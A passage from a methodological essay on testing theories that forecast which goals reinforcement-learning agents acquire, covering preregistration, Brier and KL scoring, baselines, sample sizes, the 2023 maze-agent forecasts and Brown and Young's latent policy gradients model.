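The defence works only if the researcher uses the held-out data once. Hofman and colleagues asked their six students what they would do if the test score was disappointing. Three said they would change the model and test it again on the same data, although they had just filled in a form designed to prevent that. Each new model tested on the same data has another chance to succeed by luck, just as each of the twenty worthless measures of simplicity did.

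Held-out data also can't correct for choices that affect the fitted and held-out parts alike. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts only whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100 percent of the time, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains about 35 percent of the variation. Both figures can come from properly held-out data, so a researcher who tries both approaches can publish the better one. The choice of experiment can matter as much. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number affects a language model's estimates. Depending on the version, the number shifted the estimates strongly towards it, had no effect, or shifted them away from it.

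Two choices in testing a theory of goals limit what held-out agents can show. The first is the form of the model, such as the assumption that an agent's liking for a red cross is its liking for red plus its liking for crosses. If a researcher adopts that form after looking at all the agents, the held-out agents have already influenced the theory. The second is the environment. Holding out a quarter of the agents from one maze tests whether the theory can predict other agents in that maze, but not whether it can predict agents in other games.

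On Hofman and colleagues' form, the researcher registers the problem, the data and the measure of success before training, and the details of the model before testing. They see no need to register the type of model before training, because the test score will be a valid estimate whichever type the researcher uses. That is reasonable when the aim is to build a model that works, but when the aim is to test a theory, it lets the theorist switch to a different theory between the two registrations.

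Hofman and colleagues point out that preregistration does not improve a poor measure of success or an unrepresentative dataset. It also does not stop a fitted theory from overfitting. A theory with fitted constants therefore needs both held-out results while its author is building it and a preregistered test in new environments.

### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest score is directional accuracy, the share of environments in which the forecast favours the same goal as the agents do. But it gives a forecast of 51 percent the same credit as one of 99 percent.

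Two other scores use the probabilities. Let p be the observed share of agents with a given outcome and q the share that the forecaster predicted. For K possible outcomes, Brown and Young define the Brier score as

Brier = (1/K) × Σ (p − q)²

Some authors don't divide by K, so a protocol should write the formula out. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Both scores are zero for a perfect forecast and rise as it gets worse.

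Suppose someone trains 100 agents from different seeds on levels where the cheese is in the corner. In the test, 70 pursue the corner, 20 pursue the cheese and 10 pursue neither. Four forecasts would score as follows.

| Forecast for corner, cheese, neither (percent) | Direction | Brier score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | Right | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| 98, 1, 1 | Right | 0.041 | 0.594 |
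| 40, 45, 15 | Wrong | 0.052 | 0.189 |
| 33.3 each | Tie | 0.069 | 0.297 |

The forecast of 98 percent scores better than an even split on the Brier score but much worse on the KL divergence, where it scores worse even than the forecast that got the direction wrong. This is because the KL divergence heavily penalizes calling something almost impossible when it then happens in a fifth of cases. A forecaster who could choose the score afterwards could present their own 98 percent forecast as a success or dismiss a rival's as a failure.

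The choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. If an engineer will act on a claim that an agent is safe, overconfidence is dangerous, so KL divergence is a good main score. It becomes infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens, so the rules should set a minimum probability for every outcome, such as 1 percent. For a first test of whether a theory has any predictive power, directional accuracy is probably enough, and its pass mark is the easiest to interpret.

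The test also needs a rule for ties. In Brown and Young's results, a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability gets a directional accuracy of 0 percent, because it always ties and a tie counts as wrong. Giving half a point for each tie would raise that to 50 percent, which is fairer for a forecast with no information.

### What the theory has to beat

Chance is the weakest baseline, because a two-way guess is right only half the time and very simple rules can do far better. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the named failure emerged in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always answering "no" would be right 78 percent of the time. The best forecaster, which they trained on the results of earlier cases, had a Brier score of 0.134. That is a real improvement on the 0.172 that a constant forecast of 22 percent would have scored, but a smaller one than on the 0.25 from a constant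 forecast of 50 percent.

For goals, the matching rule is to predict that the agent always learns the intended goal. This rule may be accurate in environments that nobody selected for their outcome, but predicting that the agent never learns the intended goal would do better on the published cases, so a test should include both rules.

If agents train in stages, another simple rule is that they pursue the last goal they trained on. Brown and Young fitted a version of their model that ignores everything before the last stage. It correctly identified the preferred object in 77 percent of pairs, compared with 88 percent for the full model. Both figures come from the data used to fit the models, but they suggest that a theory about the whole course of training should be compared with a baseline of about 77 percent rather than the 50 percent expected by chance.

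A forecaster could also train a smaller network and predict that the larger one will behave the same way. Chen and colleagues tried the equivalent with language models by showing forecasters how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data. Their own forecaster did better than these forecasters, even though it did not have that information. If a theory of goals could not also beat forecasts based on weaker models, engineers would learn more from a small trial run than from the theory.

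Predictions from people who know the field but don't use the theory provide another baseline, since the theory's author may be succeeding through general experience. However, experts may not be very hard to beat. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. With access to research papers, the model was right 64.4 percent of the time on questions about language processing, well ahead of the 25 experts they recruited. It was right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished ideas, so it wasn't simply remembering results.

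More recent language models can do better on some tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a machine-learning program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The models predicted the direction of the change in score correctly in 69 to 82 percent of cases. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on one task and 2 percent on another.

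Predicting how training changes a model's conduct seems to be harder. When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading models for forecasts, the models did little better than chance. The usual measure is the probability that a forecaster rates the failure as more likely in a case where it emerged than in one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and Chen and colleagues' trained forecaster scored 0.80. Language models may also be poor judges of their own reliability. In *SciPredict* (2026), a set of 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, they were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of how confident they were.

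These results are too varied to show how well a language model would forecast an agent's goal, so someone has to run one on the same environments as the theory. The model should be given the relevant papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared 13 models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that supplying research knowledge could improve their rankings more than switching to another model. This baseline needs new environments, because any current language model's training data includes text about CoinRun.

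### How many environments

Suppose the test has 20 independent environments with two candidate goals each, and the pass mark is 15 correct forecasts. Someone tossing a coin would pass with a probability of

Σ C(20, k) / 2^20, for k from 15 to 20, = 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 2.1 percent

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 forecasts are right. For a theory that is right with probability r in each environment, the corresponding sum gives these chances of passing.

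| How often the theory is right | Chance of at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 65 percent | 25 percent |
| 70 percent | 42 percent |
| 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 90 percent | 99 percent |

Twenty environments are therefore enough to detect a good theory, but not one that predicts only modestly better than chance. A theory that is right 65 percent of the time would fail the test three times out of four, so a failure would not show that a theory was worthless. The test would need about 90 environments to give such a theory an 80 percent chance of passing while keeping the same small risk of passing random guesses.

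The table also shows that passing is weak evidence that a theory beats a strong baseline. If the rule "agents learn the intended goal" is right 70 percent of the time, it will reach the pass mark of 15 out of 20 in 42 percent of tests. A test would need about 160 environments to show that a theory with 80 percent accuracy is better than a baseline known to be right 70 percent of the time.

Comparing the theory directly with the baseline can require training fewer agents. Where the two make the same forecast, the result can't favour either of them. If they disagree in only six of the 20 environments, the theory would have to win all six, which would happen by luck once in 64 tests, because winning at least five would happen by luck in 11 percent of tests. To get more disagreements, the parties can collect forecasts for a large number of environments and train agents only where the forecasts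 differ. Nobody has seen a result at that point, so this doesn't select environments for their outcome. With 20 disagreements and a pass mark of 15, a theory no better than the baseline would have a 2.1 percent chance of passing. The score would cover only the disputed cases, so it wouldn't show how often the theory is right in general.

Extra seeds do not count as extra environments. Suppose a test has four environments with five seeds each, and all five agents from an environment learn the same goal. Predictions made by tossing a coin once per environment would have a 5 in 16 (31 percent) chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 results right, because that takes only three correct tosses out of four. Twenty versions of the same maze could mislead in the same way.

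Training with several seeds is still useful, because agents with the same training can differ in their preferences. If 70 percent of agents in some environment learn the corner, testing one agent will misidentify the majority preference 30 percent of the time, and testing nine will misidentify it about 10 percent of the time. Even so, a researcher who can train 180 agents would usually learn more about a theory from 20 environments with nine seeds each than from two environments with 90 seeds each.

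### Publishing the result

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before any data exist, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan (*Practical routes to preregistration*). More than 300 journals offer this format.

Machine-learning researchers tried preregistration in 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In their proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, the organizers complained that the field usually rewards only positive results, so researchers leave out negative ones and other groups waste time repeating them. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers on subjects from object detection to quantum computing. NeurIPS hosted a second workshop in 2021. Hofman and colleagues note that registered reports are hard to organize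 because every plan needs reviewers, while anyone can deposit a dated document.

Evidence from psychology suggests that depositing a preregistration may not achieve much on its own. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often calculated the required sample size in advance, but they did not report fewer positive results. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which 44 percent of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. That comparison did not match papers by topic, so researchers may have used registered reports for riskier ideas. Still, the gap is large enough to make a promise of publication worth seeking.

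Researchers also depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies from one psychology journal. All but two deviated from their plans, and only one disclosed every deviation. A deviation can be an improvement, but readers need to know about it. In a test of a theory of goals, much of the plan can be written as a program that computes the scores from the forecasts and the agents' behaviour, which leaves less room for unnoticed changes.

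Forecasters should deposit their predictions with an outside registry. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the predictions have a date and a digital fingerprint, but the paper acknowledges that these are recorded only in the project's own files. A fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded, but not that the recorded date is genuine or that no other files exist. A forecaster who privately deposited both possible answers for every environment could later reveal only the correct ones. A public registry prevents this if it shows how many forecasts each person has made.

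Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI systems need preregistration despite the objection that they are easy to repeat, because researchers can just as easily try many versions and report the best, and publishing the code for the final version doesn't reveal the others.

Some recent papers give a full account of how their predictions turned out. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent data, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome. If a result shows a clear trend but misses its registered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend. *Reading the Gate* reports that 7 of its 14 original predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results, and gives the confidence the researchers had recorded for each. Readers can use such a list to judge how much evidence a single success provides.

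## Forecasts made in 2023 about a trained maze agent

In early 2023 a small team led by the shard theorist Alex Turner studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents and wrote down predictions along the way. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 agents, placing the cheese at random within the top right n-by-n squares of the maze for agent number n. The cheese was therefore always in the corner for the first agent, and could be almost anywhere for the fifteenth, except in the larger mazes. Turner's team picked the fifth agent because they thought it would be interesting. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, but when the cheese could be anywhere, it sometimes headed for the top right instead.

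The forecasts were about how an already trained agent would behave in new mazes, not about what training would produce.

### The questionnaire

Around the start of March, the team had finished a first round of experiments but had not released the results. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a post inviting outsiders to forecast them. He listed the main facts about the agent's training and promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. He said each team member had also recorded predictions, which they would publish in a later post.

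Some questions were open-ended, such as what the agent would do with cheese outside the top right region, and others required a probability. An appendix covered mazes with a fork, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner. For each of ten distances, five measured in a straight line and five along the path, forecasters gave the probability that shortening it, with the others held constant, would make the agent more likely to take the cheese.

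A handful of people replied, and they disagreed widely about the agent's goals. Turner had asked them to divide 100 percent between three possibilities: a single goal that the network plans to reach, several goals that become active in different situations, and something weirder. Four people gave the single goal 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 percent, and their figures for "something weirder" ranged from 5 to 99 percent. One forecaster gave a 0.001 percent chance that a little retraining could easily turn the agent into a pure cheese-seeker, while another gave 80 percent. They all had the same facts about the training, so they evidently had no common method for making forecasts from those facts.

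They agreed more about behaviour. Most expected the agent to head for the top right and to go for the cheese only if it was close, but they disagreed about what "close" meant. One, who had already talked with the team about its results, thought straight-line distance to the cheese would matter but path length would not. Another expected the agent to take the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the region where it had appeared in training.

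### What the agent did

The team published its main results on 11 March. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) reported that the agent took the cheese in 69.1 percent of mazes with a fork. The team used the agent's behaviour in 8,000 mazes to fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Using only four distances, the formula correctly predicted whether the agent would get the cheese in 83.3 percent of 2,000 further mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 69.1 percent of the time, so the formula cut the error rate by nearly half.

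The accuracy figure may be slightly too high because the team used the test mazes to choose the formula's features. They started with eleven features and kept the four whose removal lowered accuracy on those mazes. With so few features and so many mazes, this probably made little difference.

The agent was less likely to take the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner, which was the strongest of the three effects, and when it was a long walk from the fork. Among mazes with equally long walks, the agent was also less likely to take the cheese when the cheese was farther from the fork in a straight line.

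Turner had expected this on the basis of shard theory. During training, the agent had usually been close to the cheese when it went for it, so nearness on the screent might activate its drive to get the cheese, however long the path. An agent that only weighs future rewards, discounted for delay, should care only about the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall would be no better than any other cheese if both were twenty steps away. The only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began was a test for the effect of nearness on the screen.

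The fourth effect was the opposite of what the team expected. A fork far from the corner is less like the training situations, so by the same reasoning the agent should be less likely to take the cheese there. In the regression it was more likely to, and the team said they were confused. A reader suggested a sensible explanation, though only after the result was known, that a distant corner is unattractive for the same reason as distant cheese, which leaves the cheese as the better option.

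The team had expected to find at least a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and at first dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. It later concluded that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of those two. At least in the team's judgement, this counts against the forecaster who gave 80 percent to a single goal. It's harder to say whether "several goals" or "something weirder" was right, because nobody had specified what would distinguish them.

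### How much of the straight-line effect survived

Dan Braun, another reader, warned that a regression on highly correlated features can give misleading weights, even ones with the wrong sign. The two distances from fork to cheese have a correlation of 0.886. In April, Turner and Peli Grietzer, who had done the statistics, published a more careful analysis under the names Peli and Alex. They used 5,239 mazes with a fork, in which the agent took the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A formula using the first three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would take the cheese 82.4 percent of the time.

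Leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese lowered accuracy to 81.7 percent, a difference of about 7 of the roughly 1,050 mazes in each test set. When Peli and Alex repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce accuracy. This surprised them because their other findings had held up in the second batch.

The drop from leaving out path length was even smaller in the first batch, at 0.5 points, but the researchers were confident that path length matters because they had tested it directly. They had edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and this reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards it. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and the few they tried gave mixed results. The main remaining evidence for a separate straight-line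 effect is that the weight on straight-line distance stayed negative in 200 regressions on random subsets of the features. This is some support, but straight-line distance could also have a stable negative weight if it merely stood in for path length.

Peli and Alex called the evidence for the effect weak, and Turner said he would no longer have made it a headline result. The team sounded more confident in October. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which shares its title with the March post, states that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. It also reports that the conclusions "held" on a second set of 10,000 mazes, but doesn't mention that the straight-line distance had added nothing in the second batch reported in April. An appendix is more cautious. One of its tables gives the weight as +0.523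 where the April post has −0.523, probably a misprint, since the text reports that the sign never changed.

The October appendix also covers 13 agents, with about 550 mazes each. The straight-line weight was negative in nine agents, zero in three and positive in one. It was most strongly negative in the fifth agent, the one the team had chosen to study. An outsider who had picked another agent might not have noticed the effect.

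| Distance | Weight in March 2023 | Verdict in April 2023 | Sign in 13 agents, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −2.786 | Real influence | Negative in all |
| Fork to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | Real influence | Negative in all |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | Weak evidence | Negative in nine |
| Fork to corner, straight line | +1.326 | Statistical artifact | Not reported |

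The verdict on the fourth distance is uncertain. Peli and Alex distrusted any distance whose weight changed sign when they added others to the formula, but a real effect can change sign this way if a related feature was hiding it. Forks far from the corner may tend to occur in mazes where the cheese is also far from the corner, which makes the agent less likely to take the cheese. Only a regression that controls for the cheese's distance would then reveal that the fork's distance has the opposite effect. The reader's explanation could therefore still be correct. If it is, the reasoning that led the team to expect a straight-line effect gave the wrong answer about the corner.

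The distances give shard theory little support, because the effect that set it apart from ordinary reasoning about rewards has the weakest evidence. Almost anyone would have predicted the effect of path length, and several outsiders predicted the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner without relying on shard theory. Peli and Alex themselves sketched a rival explanation for these two effects, in which the agent values being near the top right at every step, assigns a fixed value to the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this explanation would predict the agent's choices in detail but thought it deserved a fair test.

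The outsiders' forecasts are difficult to score even with the results known. One forecaster gave a probability for each of the ten distances, and one of the April regressions includes six of them. If a forecast counts as right only when that distance had a clearly negative weight, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.39, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. The forecaster was most confident, at 92 percent, about the path length from cheese to corner, but its weight had the wrong sign. On the three distances that the team kept, the same forecaster scores an excellent 0.06. Several of the six distances are nearly duplicates, so the choice between these scores is largely arbitrary, and nobody had made it beforehand.

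### The missing review and the unsettled bet

Turner promised twice, in the questionnaire and with the March results, to post a review of the team's own predictions, but it seems never to have appeared. It isn't among the later posts that the forum lists as linking to the questionnaire or the results, and the listed post titled "Definitive confirmation of shard theory" is an April Fools' joke.

The outsiders didn't get full answers either. One had predicted, with 75 percent confidence, that the agent would reach less than a third of the cheese placed in the top left and bottom right of very large mazes. After the March post, a reader asked for the actual figures. Turner replied that the team did not have answers to all the questions and had included some to avoid revealing what it had found.

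The comments on the April analysis contain a more promising forecast. A reader argued that a better training method would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese, and named DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The reader was willing to bet at even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90 percent of the test mazes, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would do so in more than 99 percent. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. He offered to read up on the algorithm and propose odds, but the discussion ends before he does, so they never agreed on a bet.

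Unlike the questionnaire, this exchange was about an agent that neither side had trained, and it included numerical forecasts, so a result could prove either side wrong. The reader said that the code for the algorithm and the maze was available. Someone could still run the experiment after specifying the size of the network, the number of seeds and the kinds of maze that count. The experiment would be less useful as a test of shard theory, because neither forecast followed from a stated procedure. Turner also said that the result would not matter much for shard theory as applied to language models.

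The same reader predicted that the fifteenth agent would get the cheese more than 95 percent of the time. Turner called this a nice prediction and replied with a graph from a paper by Langosco and colleagues, who had already measured the rate.

### The six conditions

The team's forecast of a straight-line effect and the outsiders' answers need separate grades.

| Condition | The team's forecast | The outsiders' answers |
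|---|---|---|
| Dated before the result | Not publicly. The questionnaire lists the effect but not what the team expected | Mostly. They were public before the results were, but the team had already run experiments |
| Derived by a repeatable procedure | No. The reasoning was informal | No. People with the same facts gave very different answers |
| Blind to the correlate | No. The team knew where the cheese had been in training and chose the agent as interesting | No. The questionnaire included this information |
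| New environments | Partly. The mazes were random, but videos of the agents in test mazes were already available | Partly, for the same reason |
| Scoring fixed beforehand | No | No. Some questions even asked what the team would conclude |
| Published either way | Partly. The team reported awkward results but not its full list of predictions | Partly. Most answers are public, but the team published no scores |

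Turner had watched the videos before considering any experiments, so his expectations may have come partly from them as well as from shard theory. But the team published both the wrong sign and the second batch of runs, though Turner could have left them out. The episode fails as a test mainly because nobody had agreed what would count as passing.

One forecaster objected to the questions about what the team would conclude, and answered one of them with "conclude what you want%". Another commenter asked whether the team had also written down what it expected if its assumptions were false, warning that otherwise it would be easy to explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumption behind it. The team later called the positive weight for the fork's distance from the corner an artifact. That decision would be easier to judge if the team had recorded beforehand what a positive weight would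 mean for shard theory.

### A finished network and a training set-up

Even a perfect score on the questionnaire would have been weak evidence that anyone can predict goal misgeneralization from a training set-up. The four-distance formula works because the team fitted it to thousands of choices the agent made when the cheese was outside its usual region. The formula could help someone decide in which mazes to trust this agent, but an engineer who has not yet trained an agent has no such choices to fit it to.

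A forecast from the training set-up would have to explain why cheese in a 5-by-5 region produces an agent like this one. It would also have to explain a difference that Mini and colleagues mention in passing. The first two agents, with training regions up to 2-by-2, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 squares, while the third, with a 3-by-3 region, and all later agents sometimes did. The questionnaire covered only the fifth agent, so it did not test whether anyone could predict the region size at which this change would occur.

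Forecasters can also inspect the inside of a trained network. About halfway through the maze agent's network, the team found eleven channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, that tracked the position of the cheese. Raising one number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in that layer, often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze. This worked best for places in the upper right. Outsiders had given probabilities between 1 and 40 percent that changing at most 0.01 percent of the numbers would easily steer the agent to a range of places in three quarters of mazes. The team didn't report a figure that would show whether it did. Turner had guessed that the edit would work but admitted that he forgot to record a prediction before trying it.

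Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), describes a forecast from an agent that is much easier to read. The agent's policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about what is in the squares around it. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The agent trained in DistShift, a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. It solved this task consistently, but the tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to go around lava or look for the goal.

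Marton concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the intended task, then built test levels with the goal and the lava in different places, where the agent got stuck. Less readable policies failed in the same way, but a tree trained on randomly arranged levels solved the test levels.

It was easy to forecast that the agent would fail, since the designers of DistShift made it to test for misgeneralization and the goal had never moved. Reading the tree added a specific rule to the forecast, following the wall, which few people would have listed as a proxy. But Marton doesn't report a dated prediction or a failure rate. Marton also doesn't report the brief retraining that Shah and colleagues' definition calls for, so it's unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization or a capability failure.

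This method avoids the problem that Hilton's team ran into when it inspected a CoinRun agent. The tree is the whole policy, so anyone who reads it correctly knows what the agent will do in any situation. Nobody can yet read the maze agent's 3.5 million parameters that way. But the tree, like the maze agent, can be read only after training. Marton did not try to predict from the training levels that the agent would learn to follow the wall.

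## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

In May 2026, Brown and Young published a method that forecasts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. They first had to fit the method's constants to the behaviour of other agents, but did not need to observe the agent they were predicting.

### The agents and their tests

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in random 8-by-8 mazes. Each training goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, blue or red. Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and others on one goal and then another. Some agents' training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

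For the tests, Brown and Young added the color green and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, which no agent had seen in training. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put every agent in mazes with each pair and recorded how often it reached one object, the other or neither.

Most of these choices have no right answer, so the study is about which of several listed features an agent will pursue. The agents trained in two stages come closer to goal misgeneralization, because a designer who replaced the first goal with the second would not want an agent that still pursued the first.

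Forecasting such choices is feasible only if they follow some pattern, and earlier evidence was discouraging. Dorn and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals and that their choice was "often inexplicable". Brown and Young's agents were more orderly. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

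P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Here V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects, so a 100-point lead for A means that the agent chooses A 64 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C therefore usually prefers A to C. Because the scores are fitted to the agent's own choices, this result isn't yet a forecast from training. It does mean that a forecaster has to predict only 24 scores for each agent instead of 276 pairwise preferences.

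### How early goals affect later ones

Agents trained in two stages kept much of what they had learned in the first. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage agents, those whose first goal had a feature that the second lacked valued that feature much more than similar agents did whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

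When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. Reversing the order of two such goals could change an agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

The training curves fit this account. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents had no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

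Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a mathematical theory of this effect in 1972, and Brown and Young acknowledge that their method closely resembles it. Someone could have used the 1972 theory to predict blocking in maze agents before anyone trained them, but Brown and Young do not report making such a prediction.

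### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their method latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten latent variables, numbers that nobody observes directly, and simulates how training would change them.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes. The list has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else.
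2. Calculate the object's value as v = φ · Sw, where w is the list of latent variables and S is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. The value of a red cross is then the value of red plus the value of a cross.
3. Turn values into choices. The probability that the agent reaches object a rather than object b or neither is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither, which has a value of zero.
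4. Simulate training by changing w in small steps that increase P + τh(P). P is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which is largest when P is one half. The constant τ controls how strongly this second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain.
5. If there is another training stage, start it with the values of w that the last one produced.

The diagonal entries of S determine how quickly agents come to value each feature. The other entries allow training on one feature to change how much an agent values another, for example when it confuses two similar shapes.

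When there is no distractor, the simulated training settles once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The result is approximately

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

The expression 1/τ − φ · Sw_old is how far the goal's value still falls short of its target. If the agent already values one of the goal's features, the shortfall is smaller, so the other feature has less value to gain.

All 298 agents share the same 57 constants. Brown and Young keep only the 55 entries in the upper triangle of S, then add τ and a common starting value for w. They fit these constants by computer so that the simulated choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is 1/0.698, or about 1.43. A simulated agent at that value reaches the training goal 81 percent of the time when the maze contains no other goal.

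### A worked example

Suppose S is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every latent variable starts at zero. Each latent variable is then the value of one feature. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a red diamond.

The red cross starts with a value of zero, 1.43 below the target, and its two features share the increase equally. When the second stage begins, the red diamond already has a value of 0.72 because it is red, so red and diamond share only the remaining 0.72.

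| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red diamond only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

The example reproduces all three effects. The cross keeps its value through the second stage because nothing in that stage reduces it. Red becomes stronger, and the diamond ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training.

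If the two-stage agent is offered a red ring and a blue cross, it should take the ring 49 percent of the time, the cross 34 percent and neither 17 percent. If it had trained on both goals at once, its values would be 0.96 for red and 0.48 each for cross and diamond, and the forecast would be almost the same, at 50, 31 and 19 percent. Testing the effect of order therefore requires a choice between a cross and a diamond in a colour the agent never trained on. If both are blue, the two-stage agent should take the cross 46 percent of the time and the diamond 32 percent, while an agent trained on both goals at once should take each 38 percent of the time.

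A distractor changes the calculation, because each training step also lowers the value of the distractor's features. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond and all values start at zero. In the first step, cross gains two units of value and red gains one for every unit that diamond loses. Red gains less than cross because it belongs to the distractor as well as the goal.

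### How accurate the predictions were

Brown and Young scored the method mainly by KL divergence, where lower is better. They compared it with a forecast that gives all three outcomes equal probability and with altered versions of the method, including one that ignores the order of the training stages and one that considers only the last stage.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Full method | Order ignored | Last stage only | Equal odds |
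|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | The same agents | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Three quarters of agents | The other quarter | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| One-stage agents | Two-stage agents | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Agents without distractors | Agents with distractors | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

Holding out a random quarter of the agents barely raised the loss, so the 57 constants are not overfitted to particular agents. But this is an easy test, because a held-out agent trained on a red cross and then a blue ring is likely to closely resemble some of the agents used for fitting.

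The third row is more impressive because the method had about half the loss of the equal-odds forecast on two-stage agents, even though its constants were fitted only to one-stage agents. It also clearly beat the version that uses only the last stage, so knowing what an agent learned first improves a forecast of what it will do.

The fourth row is harder to evaluate because none of the altered versions ignores the distractor. If distractors had little effect on what agents learned, these agents would have been no harder to predict than the others.

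Training order seems to matter less than Brown and Young's individual examples might suggest. Ignoring it raised the loss by only 1 percent when the constants were fitted to all agents, and by 9 percent on two-stage agents when the constants were fitted to one-stage agents. The worked example suggests this is partly because most of the 276 pairs don't set the features that depend on order against each other, so a real effect of order can almost disappear from the average.

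To see how much the method could still improve, Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices. A separate value for each feature gave a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible for any method that adds the values of colour and shape. The full method therefore achieved 89 percent of the improvement over equal odds possible for such a method. Giving every object its own value lowered the loss further, to 0.092, so an agent's liking for a red cross is not exactly its liking for red plus its liking for crosses. When S had no entries off the diagonal, allowing for combinations of features also cut the loss, from 0.177 to 0.161.

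The method predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7 percent of pairs. Accuracy fell to 79.0 percent when Brown and Young removed the "neither" outcome and rescaled the other two probabilities to add up to 100 percent. Rescaling can't change which object the method ranks higher, so the fall must come from pairs that had been left out as near-ties. For example, if an agent reaches one object 4 percent of the time and the other 2 percent, the gap is too small for the pair to count until rescaling changes the figures to 67 and 33 percent. The method is evidently worse at predicting preferences between objects that an agent seldom pursues. By the same measure, the version that uses only the last stage was correct 71.7 percent of the time.

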